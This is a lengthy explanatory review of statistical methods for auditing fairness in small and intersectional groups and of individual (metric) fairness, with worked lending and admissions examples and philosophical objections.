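If Alice has a true probability, a fair score equals it, but nobody can check whether her score does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* makes this point about insurance. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the customer's expected claims. An insurer can calculate expected claims only for a class, such as people of the same age or sex, so nobody can test whether an individual's premium is fair.

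On Höltgen's view, a person has no true probability for the score to match. Alice can still object to the method, for example because it ignores her occupation or because it is accurate only for groups that matter to the lender. Dawid suggests that a law could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use. This would make assessments less detailed but more reliable, and people could appeal if they could show that the assessment left out something relevant to their case.

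Roth and colleagues propose attaching a set of outcomes to a model so that anyone can contest its scores by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the model's average score for it is far enough from the outcomes, the owner must correct the model. Alice could win such a challenge on behalf of nurses or tenants, but not on behalf of herself alone, because a group of one is too small.

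## How can an auditor judge a group that is small but not empty?

Three people who share a combination of protected attributes give an auditor some evidence, but too little to measure a rate. The auditor can give the group less weight, presume that the system treats it well or badly until the data show otherwise, use an assumption in place of the missing data, or merge the group with others. As the group gets smaller, the verdict depends more on this choice and less on how the system treated the members.

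### Objections to weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues give small groups less weight by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier may have a gap of up to 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but up to 20 points for one that makes up a twentieth. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. Disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data, so an audit can apply the lower standard even to a group that is large in the population.

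They set three requirements for a measure that has to work on small groups:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others, such as groups with a history of discrimination. It does not have to be higher for them.
- Consistent conceptualization: the measure must apply one idea of fairness, such as equality, without exceptions.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not reward a company for collecting less data, or for making predictions it knows to be wrong.

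Weighting by group share fails the first requirement and also the third. In the paper's example of a classifier with 15% accuracy for a minority and 85% overall, raising the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20% raises the weighted gap from 0.007 to 0.14. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.014, which is ten times too small.) In practice the increase would be a little smaller, because a larger minority share also lowers overall accuracy. If accuracy for everyone else stays the same, overall accuracy falls to about 72% and the weighted gap becomes 0.11, which is still 16 times the original.

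Himmelreich and colleagues checked whether this happens with real data. They trained models on a growing share of the records from one small subgroup at a time and recalculated its weighted gap. The gap rose for every small subgroup in data on incomes and bank customers. In data on medical spending and Titanic passengers, it rose for nearly all of them, at least at first. When the whole dataset grew evenly, the gap stayed level or fell. Weighting by population shares removes the bad incentive but still sets a lower standard for small groups.

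A measure by Molina and Loiseau breaks the second requirement because it makes exceptions to equality, allowing a small expected number of people to face discrimination of any severity. Statistical parity breaks the third, because a lender who knew exactly who would repay could still improve its parity by rejecting some of those people. Measures that compare ratios of rates between groups apply equality consistently but fail for groups of one. A deterministic classifier gives each such group an acceptance rate of 0% or 100%, so the ratio between two of them is 1, zero, infinite or undefined.

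### Presuming the model fair or unfair

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that hold every group to the same minimum, such as 70% accuracy. The optimist's test presumes that the model meets the minimum for every group, and fails the model only if the data show that some group falls short. The pessimist's test presumes that some group falls short, and passes the model only if the data rule this out for every group. For a group with n members and a measured accuracy of a, the scores are:

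- optimist's score = a + 1.64 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)
- pessimist's score = a − 1.64 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

The model's overall score is its lowest group score. The optimist calls a model fair up to that level of accuracy, and the pessimist calls the model unfair above that level.

For tiny groups, the two tests give opposite verdicts on almost any data. The table shows this for a minimum accuracy of 70%. It uses exact probabilities because the formulas are unreliable for small groups. Each test overturns its presumption only if the result had at most a 5% chance of occurring at an accuracy of exactly 70%.

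| Group members | Optimist fails the model if | Pessimist passes it if | Results on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never | All |
| 3 | 0 decisions are right | Never | 1 to 3 right |
| 9 | 3 or fewer are right | All 9 are right | 4 to 8 right |
| 30 | 16 or fewer are right | 26 or more are right | 17 to 25 right |
| 100 | 61 or fewer are right | 78 or more are right | 62 to 77 right |

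With a group of one, neither test can overturn its presumption, so the optimist passes the model even if it was wrong about that person, and the pessimist fails it even if it was right. The pessimist cannot pass a model on a group with fewer than nine members, which means one such group is enough to fail any model.

The optimist's test is even weaker when it covers many groups, because limiting false alarms requires a stricter threshold for each group. For the 2,592 European groups, a standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 2,592. The test then cannot fail the model over a group with fewer than ten members, even if every decision about them is wrong.

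This problem doesn't show in the formulas, because their margin is zero for a single decision, whether correct or incorrect. Both scores are then 1 or 0, and the tests agree based on one case. Averaging several models can instead produce an accuracy below zero. In a survey of young Americans, Himmelreich and colleagues found a group with one member, a Hawaiian girl under 18. They had averaged three models, and her group's pessimist's score was −0.106, which is what the formula gives if two of the three were right about her. That became the pessimist's score for the whole dataset. In German credit data, a group of two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under set the pessimist's score at 0.12.

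Both tests require enough accuracy for everyone, not equal accuracy. A model that is 71% accurate for one large group and 99% accurate for another can pass both. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer this standard partly because nobody can meet it by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Someone who thinks fairness means equality would not accept it as a replacement for equal accuracy.

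The optimist's test could also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group. The optimist's score is 1 if the group has ten members and 0.82 if it has 1,000, although the model has not changed. Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on 18 datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, after dropping two on which their models made no mistakes. They retrained the models with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the records from the group that set the score. Both scores tended to rise, because the models improved faster than the margins shrank.

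This result is encouraging for a company that uses the new data to retrain its model. A company that collects data only for an audit would get no such improvement, and its optimist's score would tend to fall. Some of the models' predictions were also about people in their training data, which may have inflated the measured accuracy.

### A Bayesian estimate for small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tests for statistical parity with two methods. It compares the acceptance rate p in a group of n people with the rate q among the other m people. For large groups, it uses the normal approximation, in which the 95% interval for the gap is:

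(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

The test reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. It uses this formula only if each of four categories has at least 30 people: accepted and rejected members of the group, and accepted and rejected people outside it.

For smaller groups, the test uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with an assumption about how plausible each possible rate is (the prior) and updates it with the data. The prior here is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions that add up to 1. By default, it treats every combination of the four proportions as equally plausible, which changes the estimated rate as if the group had one more accepted person and one more rejected person. A computer then draws many sets of proportions from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as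 the interval.

Suppose a lender rejects all three members of a group and approves 500 of 1,000 other applicants, so the others' approval rate is close to 50%. Under the default prior, the probability that the group's true approval rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)⁴. This equals 2.5% at x = 0.006 and 97.5% at x = 0.60, so there is a 95% probability that the group's rate is between 0.6% and 60%. The table gives the corresponding range for each possible result.

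| Approved | Bayesian range for the group's rate | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1% to 60% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 7% to 81% | −20% to 87% |
| 2 of 3 | 19% to 93% | 13% to 120% |
| 3 of 3 | 40% to 99% | 100% to 100% |

Under the normal approximation, three rejections in a group of three would count as proof of discrimination, and three approvals as proof of favouritism. The Bayesian ranges all include 50%, so no result for three people can count as a violation. The paper calls this a no-power zone. The zone is larger when a system rejects most people. If it rejects 90% of everyone else, the test cannot find that it disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if it rejects all of them.

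When a lender approves most applicants, however, a single rejection can be enough for the test to report a violation. If a group's only member is rejected, the interval for the group's approval rate runs from 1% to 84%, so the test reports a violation if the lender approves 90% of everyone else. But a lender that ignored group membership would still reject 10% of people, so if everyone were a group of one, the test would wrongly flag 10% of the groups. The paper describes its intervals as calibrated for any sample size. That is true when averaged over the prior, but not at every approval rate.

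The prior can also pull an estimate in the wrong direction, and for a group of two people, the choice of prior matters more than the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* examines two girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "other" in a well-known dataset of American incomes. The model predicted a high income for neither of them, but for about 20% of everyone else. With the two imaginary people added, the group's estimated rate is one in four, so the group appears slightly favoured. The interval for the gap runs from −0.19 to 0.49. With priors based on the training data instead of the default, the top of the interval fell to between 0.00 and 0.04, depending on the prior's weight.

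The paper compared its test with a common rule that flags any gap above 0.1. The comparison used models trained and audited on 20 random splits each of the income data and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among American defendants. The fixed rule flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero and missed some large groups with small but well-supported gaps. No single cut-off for the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues reproduced the test's results. These findings show that the methods disagree, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets.

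Switching to the Bayesian method prevented some dubious findings. On the income data, the test reported 1,159 violations over all groups and splits when it used the normal approximation for groups with as few as one person in a category, and 1,097 with the recommended minimum of 30. The total barely changed for any minimum between 10 and 1,000, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

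### Enforcing fairness only on larger groups

A designer can instead stop judging the smallest groups separately. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* enforces fairness on chosen unions of subgroups, such as all women or all women over 60, and on single subgroups above a minimum size. For each of these sets, it compares the whole distribution of scores inside the set with the distribution outside, not just the acceptance rates. Training uses a second model to find the weighted combination of sets that is easiest to predict from the scores, and adjusts the main model to make that combination harder to predict. The method needs only one second model however many sets there are, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

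The paper proves that the sampling error depends mainly on the smallest set. Apart from a term for the complexity of the models, the error is at most

2B × √(2 × log(2nK) / s)

where n is the number of people, K is the number of sets, s is the size of the smallest set (or of the rest of the population, if that is smaller), and B is a limit on the size of the values being compared, here 1. Because K appears only inside a logarithm, adding sets costs little, but shrinking the smallest one costs a lot.

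The method's hardest case is a dataset of 1,994 American communities, where the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. The dataset's 18 protected attributes define 262,144 possible subgroups, but only 1,180 occur in the data, and 1,175 of those each contain at most 1% of the communities. The method enforced fairness on the five larger subgroups and on every set defined by one or two attributes. At equal accuracy, it was fairer on single attributes than the method of Kearns and colleagues. It also beat a method that considers only single attributes, both on those attributes and on subgroups. On three datasets with few tiny subgroups, it offered little or no advantage.

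An auditor can learn little from these results about the tiny subgroups themselves. The paper measures subgroup fairness by multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share of the data, so one community among 800 can add at most 0.00125 to the measure. The theorem does not help either, because for a set of ten communities, or about 1% of the training data, its formula gives an error above 2, although the gap cannot exceed 1. In the paper's further experiment with large, medium and small subgroups, lowering the minimum size still did not guarantee fairness for the small ones.

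Belonging to larger sets gives members of a tiny subgroup only weak protection. If a lender rejects three members of a set of 100, the set's approval rate falls by at most three percentage points.

### Searching for the worst group

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, look for the group with the largest maximum subgroup discrepancy. This is the difference between a group's share of the people who get a yes and its share of the people who get a no:

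| P(group | yes) − P(group | no) |

Women make up 29% of the applicants approved by the lender in the first section (20 of 70) and 62% of those it rejected (80 of 130), so the discrepancy is 0.33. Němeček and colleagues proved that this figure always equals the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues divided by P(yes) × P(no). The weighted gap for women is 0.075, and 0.075 / (0.35 × 0.65) is 0.33. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is worst by both measures, and both give little weight to small groups. If the lender rejects a person who is alone in her group, the discrepancy is only 1/130, or 0.008.

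They improve the search by using mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Given enough time, it can prove that no group is worse than the one it found. In samples of 50,000 people from the 2018 census survey of California, it found clearly worse groups than Kearns and colleagues' shortcut did when both searched the same broad class. A classifier that passes an audit with the shortcut may therefore still exceed the tolerance.

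They also used the search in training. The algorithm generates a classifier, finds a group whose weighted gap in false positive rates exceeds the tolerance, adds a rule that forbids this gap, and repeats. The five datasets had between 1,229 and 56 million possible groups, but training never needed more than 47 such rules. Each model trained for up to four hours on data from 10,000 people. It met the tolerance, usually 0.01, almost exactly on that data, and on new people the worst violation was mostly below 1.5 times the tolerance.

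With 10,000 people and a tolerance of 0.01, a group passes automatically if it contains fewer than 100 people with a negative label. An exact search can guarantee that no group breaks the rule, but it does not change which groups the rule protects.

### Penalising only gaps larger than the noise

If a designer penalises every gap during training, the model may learn to equalise chance differences in one dataset. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, called the significant excess. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's 95% interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For an interval from −0.30 to −0.05, the significant excess is 0.05. A model's score is the average excess over all groups.

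The intervals come from the size-adaptive test, but that test is too slow to run at every step of training. The training method therefore uses a likelihood-ratio statistic, Λ, which measures how much better two separate rates explain the data than one shared rate. It penalises a group's gap by roughly

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × |gap| / √Λ)

so the penalty begins when √Λ exceeds 1.96. A small extra term applies to every group, because otherwise the model would stop improving once its gaps came close to the threshold.

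Dividing each gap by its standard error works badly for small groups. If a model accepts all of a group's members or rejects them all, the estimated standard error is close to zero and the ratio becomes enormous. In the paper's test of this method on the income data, 2.7% of the groups accounted for 99% of the penalty.

The likelihood ratio avoids that, but it can still be too sensitive. If a model clearly rejects all three members of a group and accepts half of everyone else, √Λ is about √(−6 × ln 0.5), or 2.04. That is enough to trigger a penalty, although a fair coin would reject all three one time in eight. The size-adaptive test would not report a violation for the same group. The paper uses the likelihood ratio only to guide training and uses the test to decide whether there is a violation.

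The experiments compared the method with an ordinary penalty on all gaps in true positive rates. The comparison used each method's most accurate setting among those that cut the average significant excess by at least half. Accuracy here means log loss, which is lower for better predictions and equals 0.693 for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

| Dataset | Average group size in training | Log loss, significance-aware | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
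|---|---|---|---|
| American incomes | 20 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 71 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 16 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 53 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| American health coverage | 352 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

For COMPAS, the ordinary penalty cut the excess by only 49%. The advantage is clearest on the income data, where groups were small but many had well-supported gaps. The size-adaptive test confirmed an average of 61 gaps among about 221 groups in that data, after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was built to reduce significant excess, the measure used here.

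In the German credit data, the test confirmed an average of only 0.3 gaps among 31 groups, so there was almost nothing to correct. The significance-aware method kept the log loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the significance threshold, the same penalty raised the log loss to about 0.69, no better than giving everyone a 50% chance.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated groups with a true gap of 0.15 and only five to eight positive labels. The ordinary penalty reduced the measured gap by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on new people. At a similar log loss, the significance-aware method reduced it by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on new people, so more of its improvement carried over. The results varied a lot between runs, and the paper describes the benefits in this simulation as directional, not statistically significant.

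Like the optimist's test, the method treats a gap as noise until the data show otherwise, so a real gap in a small group can go uncorrected. A company could also lower its score by auditing fewer people, since smaller samples give wider intervals.

### One rejected applicant under each method

Suppose a lender approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and one of those it rejects is a woman who would have repaid and who is the only member of her group. The methods treat her case very differently.

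| Method | Result for her group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by group share | Gap of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, which passes a tolerance of 0.005 | Lower standard for small groups |
| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 1/100 − 0 = 0.01, which passes the equivalent tolerance of 0.056 | Lower standard for small groups, and long computation |
| Optimist's test, 70% minimum | Passes, as it would after any decision | Bad treatment of small groups goes unnoticed |
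| Pessimist's test, 70% minimum | Fails, as it would after any decision | Every group needs at least nine members |
| Size-adaptive test | Fails, with an interval of −0.89 to −0.06 | Verdict depends on the prior |
| Fairness on large sets only | No separate check | No guarantee for small groups |
| Significance-aware training | No check, because it skips groups of one | Real gaps may remain |

Only the size-adaptive test gives a result that depends on the decision about her. But it uses only acceptance rates, so it would give the same result for any of the 100 rejected applicants who was alone in a group, whether or not they would have repaid.

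### Evidence other than outcomes

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a small group without a confirmed gap as unresolved, not as fairly treated. An auditor should report the raw gap, its interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Readers can then distinguish a group of 5,000 with no visible problem from a group of five that is too small to judge. The auditor can also collect more data, pool similar groups, or apply a rule that does not depend on statistical significance.

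If there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests looking at how the system makes its decisions: which features it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the result, and what practices the organisation's documents describe. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a statistical check of this kind, which calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess people's protected attributes from those contributions. If it guesses better than chance, the system uses different reasoning for different groups, even if their acceptance rates are equal. The second model needs examples to learn from, so it is of little use for a group of three. But an auditor can read a written rule, such as the seniority system in the General Motors case, and ask whom it would disadvantage, however few people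 it has affected so far.

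## Can similarity between people take the place of groups?

An auditor can learn little from the rates for a group of three people and almost nothing from the rates for a group of one. Metric fairness compares people in pairs instead of using rates, so the number of others who share their attributes doesn't matter. But someone has to decide how similar any two people are, and most objections to metric fairness concern that decision.

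### Three applicants

Dwork and colleagues write the condition as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. Here M(x) lists the chances that the system gives x of each outcome, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d is the distance between the people. If the only outcomes are yes and no, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two chances of a yes. This is a Lipschitz condition, like the smoothness assumption for prediction intervals, but it restricts the system's decisions and assumes nothing about people's true chances.

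Suppose Nadia, Omar and Pia apply for a loan. On average, the lender would earn $100 from lending to Nadia, lose $20 on Omar and lose $150 on Pia, so it wants to approve only Nadia. A regulator has set the distances in the table.

| Pair | Distance | Difference in chances if only Nadia gets a loan | Difference under the best permitted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia and Omar | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
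| Omar and Pia | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Nadia and Pia | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

The lender's plan violates the condition for both pairs that include Nadia. The best option the condition permits gives Nadia a 45% chance, Omar 35% and Pia none. Nadia's distance from Pia limits her to 45%, and her distance from Omar then requires the lender to give him at least 35%, although it expects to lose money on him. The expected profit falls from $100 to $38. Dwork and colleagues showed that finding the best option is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

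A plain difference is a weak test when all the chances are small. If one person has a 2% chance of a job interview and another has 1%, the difference is only one percentage point, but the first person is twice as likely to get one. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D based on ratios. It takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of any outcome, which is 0.69 here. With this version, the lender could not give Nadia some chance and Pia none, because the ratio would be infinite.

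Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a hard cut-off can also turn scores that satisfy the condition into decisions that violate it. An auditor therefore has to check the final decisions.

### How large a gap between groups can remain

Metric fairness is defined without reference to groups, but it limits the gaps between them. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees approximate statistical parity between two groups exactly when the Earthmover distance between them is small. For two groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each member of one group with a different member of the other.

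In the lender example from the first section, 50 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women have a score of 0.8, and everyone else has 0.2. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores. Seventy of the women can each be matched with a man who has the same score. The other 30 women have scores of 0.2 and must be matched with men who have 0.8. The average distance across the 100 pairs is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, so any rule that satisfies the condition keeps the two groups' acceptance rates within 18 percentage points of each other.

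The lender's actual gap is 30 points. The lender breaks the condition because it approves everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores 0.2, although these applicants are only 0.6 apart. A lottery that gave each applicant a chance equal to their score would meet the condition, and it would accept 50% of men and 32% of women. Whether that 18-point gap is acceptable depends on whether the scores fairly measure the distance between applicants.

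### One bad pair is enough

If the lender's fixed rule approves Nadia and rejects Omar, that pair alone proves a violation. The auditor does not need to know whether either of them would repay, or anything about other applicants. The auditor can even test the system on invented applicants, including ones with profiles that nobody in the data has. A violation of calibration for one person can't be proved this way, because a single repayment or default is compatible with any score between 0 and 1.

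This depends on knowing each person's chances as well as the distance between them. If the lender holds a lottery, Nadia may win and Omar may lose even when the odds are fair, so the auditor has to read the odds from the system or run it many times.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that this kind of proof is part of what makes a notion of fairness individual. In their view, such a notion should compare people with each other, and any failure to satisfy it should leave finite evidence of unfairness. Metric fairness meets both requirements once the distance is known.

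Ben-David and colleagues also want to identify whom the unfairness harms. The condition of Dwork and colleagues is symmetric, so it shows that the lender treats Nadia and Omar too differently, but not which of them has the complaint. Ranking the outcomes resolves this. A loan is better than a refusal, so Omar can complain. If a yes meant jail, the person with the higher chance of a yes could complain instead. Ben-David and colleagues use their framework to compare classifiers that are all somewhat unfair and to measure how the harm falls on different subgroups. The framework also keeps the evidence about each individual, which a person could use to contest a decision.

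### Allowing a few bad pairs

A computer can check every pair among 10,000 past applicants. But new applicants form new pairs, and a system that passes on past data may still discriminate against a small group that the data left out. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore ask for slightly less:

P[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

Here x and x′ are two people drawn at random, and h(x) is the chance that x gets a yes. With γ = 0.05, Nadia's and Omar's chances may differ by up to 0.15 instead of 0.10. With α = 0.01, one random pair in 100 may differ by more than its limit allows, even with the extra 0.05.

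Checking a finished system is cheap. If 300 separate random pairs contain no violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs do. Training a system takes more data, because a flexible learner may find a rule that is fair only on its training data. Rothblum and Yona proved that this is unlikely if the number of people is at least about

r² × ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² × ε_γ²)

Then, except with probability δ, every rule that meets the limits α and γ on the sample also meets the limits α + ε_α and γ + ε_γ in the whole population. The number r measures how flexible the family of rules is, meaning how well its members can fit random noise. For a choice among a million rules, r² is about 14. With the allowances ε_α and ε_γ both at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of about 6.6 million people, ignoring constants. Halving both allowances multiplies this by 16.

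Pairs that share a person are not independent evidence, because if the system treats one person oddly, every pair with that person in it may show a violation. In their proof, Rothblum and Yona therefore match each person in the sample with only one other, which turns 1,000 people into 500 independent comparisons. They also replace the all-or-nothing count of violations with one that rises gradually as the difference in treatment grows. The second allowance, ε_γ, accounts for the error from that approximation.

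The guarantee protects every group whose share of the population is well above α, even if nobody names the groups in advance. On average, the system treats members of such a group much as it treats similar people outside it. Zhao and colleagues proved that no test can verify calibration for all large groups at once if profiles never repeat. Metric fairness avoids that obstacle because an auditor can look up both the distance between two people and the probabilities the system assigns them, whereas calibration depends on true probabilities that nobody can observe.

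Individuals and small groups have no such protection. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population appears in about 1% of random pairs, so with α = 0.01 there is no limit on how badly a system may treat its members. In a population of a million, the group has 5,000 people, the same number that the size-weighted constraint of Kearns and colleagues leaves unprotected at a tolerance of 0.005.

Random pairs may also rarely contain two similar people. Suppose each applicant is close to only one in every 1,000 others and at the maximum distance of 1 from the rest. The condition then restricts only one random pair in 1,000, so a system passes at α = 0.01 however it treats people who are nearly identical. To catch this, an auditor has to look for close pairs instead of drawing pairs at random.

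Insisting on no violations at all has its own cost, because it can make an easy learning problem practically impossible. Rothblum and Yona show this with two ways of measuring distance:

- In one, everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else. Nothing is forbidden, and a simple rule predicts every label correctly.
- In the other, each person has one hidden counterpart at distance 0 who has the opposite label. Any fair rule must treat the two alike, so it is wrong half the time.

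Rothblum and Yona hide the counterparts with cryptography, so no fast algorithm can determine which measure it has. An algorithm that must never be unfair has to act as if the counterparts exist, and it does little better than guessing even when they don't. Allowing a small α removes the problem, because a random pair is almost never two counterparts. Rothblum and Yona concede that these distances are contrived, and more natural ones may be easier to work with.

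### Learning the distance from comparisons

Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They point to measures already in use, such as credit scores and a cardiology system that looks for similar patients. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu avoid specifying the distance at all. They rely on an auditor who recognises unfair treatment without stating how similar the people are, and the system learns from the auditor's objections as it makes decisions. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) generalises this kind of auditing and gives learning algorithms that need far less computation.

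Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn an explicit distance from easier questions. They would ask a doctor whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. They assume that the distance has the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

where x and y are lists of features and K is a table of weights to be learned. If K gives missed payments a weight of 4 and income a weight of 1, a difference of one missed payment counts as a distance of 2, and a difference of one unit of income as 1. K can also give weight to combinations of features, but Olson and colleagues assume that only a few combinations matter.

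Experts make mistakes, especially when the answer is close. Olson and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which an expert judges i to be closer to j than to k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)))

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert gives the right answer 88% of the time. If they are equal, each answer is equally likely. The method first uses the answers to roughly estimate all the distances, then adjusts K in small steps to make the observed answers more probable. After T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e^−T + 1/n.

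To test the method, Olson and colleagues generated a random K for each dataset, simulated the experts' answers, and learned a distance from them. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the learned distance and measured its fairness under both distances. To do this, they moved each person to a nearby point where the network does worse and divided the new error by the old one. A value close to 1 means that small changes barely increase the error.

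| Dataset | Learned distance | True distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent features | 1.0066 | 1.0032 | 0.34% |
| Synthetic, correlated features | 1.0022 | 0.9962 | 0.60% |
| Employment | 0.9999 | 0.9980 | 0.19% |
| Credit card default | 0.9982 | 1.0028 | 0.46% |
| Diabetes | 1.0009 | 0.9995 | 0.14% |

The learned distance was a good substitute for the true one in every case. But a network that ignored its input would also score exactly 1 on this measure, so readers should also consider the network's accuracy. A computer generated the answers from the same model that the method assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a distance of this form, but not that people's judgments follow one.

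The number of questions is a practical obstacle. The synthetic datasets had 120 people, and the simulation used answers to half of all possible questions about them, about 840,000. At ten seconds each, answering them would take one expert more than a year of full-time work. The theory also assumes answers to a fixed share of all possible questions, so the number of answers needed grows with the cube of the number of people.

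### Is similar treatment enough?

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) accepts metric fairness as a useful tool but denies that it defines fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court system that raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. A defender could call these systems bad or unjust, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected student who called the decision unfair would be using the word correctly, and that a definition that permits such treatment does little to make systems more ethical.

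These examples leave open whether fairness at least requires treating similar people similarly. Fleisher thinks it often does, but reports an argument by Johnson and Jordan that the principle would forbid sharp age limits, such as a minimum age for driving. Under metric fairness, the chance of getting a licence would instead have to rise gradually with age.

A distance learned from people's judgments can inherit their biases. Olson and colleagues assume that experts make independent mistakes, which average out over many answers. Fleisher points out that a bias the experts share does not average out. If they all take a missed payment more seriously when the borrower is a woman, more answers will only reproduce that prejudice more precisely. Fleisher's remedy is to check group rates as well, since a bias too small to notice in any one comparison may be obvious in the total.

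A more basic objection is that similarity cannot settle what counts as fair. Fleisher compares two universities. One has learned a preference for white applicants from its past decisions, and this preference predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation. Each university can define a distance between applicants that takes race into account, and can treat similar applicants similarly by that distance. Anyone who thinks only the second university is fair must have decided that before choosing a distance.

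Defenders can accept this and still find the distance useful. Once people have made their moral judgments, they can use the distance to record them in one place and the condition to find decisions that contradict those judgments. Fleisher considers this reply promising, but only where a coherent distance exists.

### Values with no common scale

Fleisher argues that sometimes no such distance exists. In one example, Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and the same score of 1300 on the SAT, an American admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both achievements and cannot decide between the applicants. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. This slightly improves her application, but the committee may reasonably remain undecided.

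Fleisher tries to turn these judgments into distances from an ideal applicant, Alice:

- The committee was undecided at first, so Bridget and Claire were equally far from Alice.
- The committee is still undecided, so Bridget and the improved Claire are equally far from Alice.
- Claire has improved, so she is now closer to Alice than she was.

No set of numbers can satisfy all three statements. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure, which seems true of community and intellectual achievement here. One could replace the distance with a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, but Fleisher notes that a ranking would not show how different two people are and so would restrict decisions less.

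The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exactly equal distance. A committee could instead accept a rough distance that moves Claire 0.01 closer to Alice, without treating that as a reason to admit her. Metric fairness allows this, because it only limits how much the applicants' chances may differ and never requires the committee to prefer whoever is closer to the ideal. It is harder to decide how far apart Bridget and Claire are, and that distance limits how differently the committee may treat them. If nothing makes 0.1 a better answer than 0.5, metric fairness doesn't settle whether their chances may differ greatly.

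### Gaming the condition

Even with a good distance, a designer can satisfy the condition and still harm a particular group. Räz shows that a system remains fair by this standard after any change that never moves two people's scores further apart. One such change squeezes together a range of scores in which the targeted group is common. In the invented example below, each score is a person's chance of a loan. The lender lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and reduces all higher scores by 0.1, so no two scores move further apart.

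| Original chance | Women | Men | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average before | 48% | 48% | |
| Average after | 40% | 44% | |

The change breaks statistical parity without violating metric fairness. A designer can also make it by accident, for example by sorting people into a few risk bands.

The other change reverses the order of scores within a range. A lender could reflect the scores from 0.5 to 0.6 so that 0.5 stays the same and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and lower everything above 0.6 by 0.2. An applicant who had 0.6 now has a worse chance than one who had 0.5, but no two people's scores are further apart than before. If the range contains many members of one group, the lender can favour its weaker applicants over its stronger ones. The self-fulfilling prophecy, which Dwork and colleagues designed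 their condition to prevent, works this way.

Both methods work only if one group is much more common than the other in some range of scores, and both harm other people in or above that range. Räz suggests checking that a system preserves the order of applicants, which exposes a reversal but not a squeeze. Räz also suggests combining metric fairness with group measures, which can reveal both problems.

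A designer can also get around the condition through the choice of features. If the records include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, the designer can set the distance between any two people to 1. Every system then satisfies the condition, because the chances it gives two people can never differ by more than 1. Basing the distance on people's true chances of an outcome may not help. Räz considers a rule that requires equal treatment only for people whose chances are exactly the same. If the records are so detailed that hardly any two people have the same chance, the rule restricts almost nothing.

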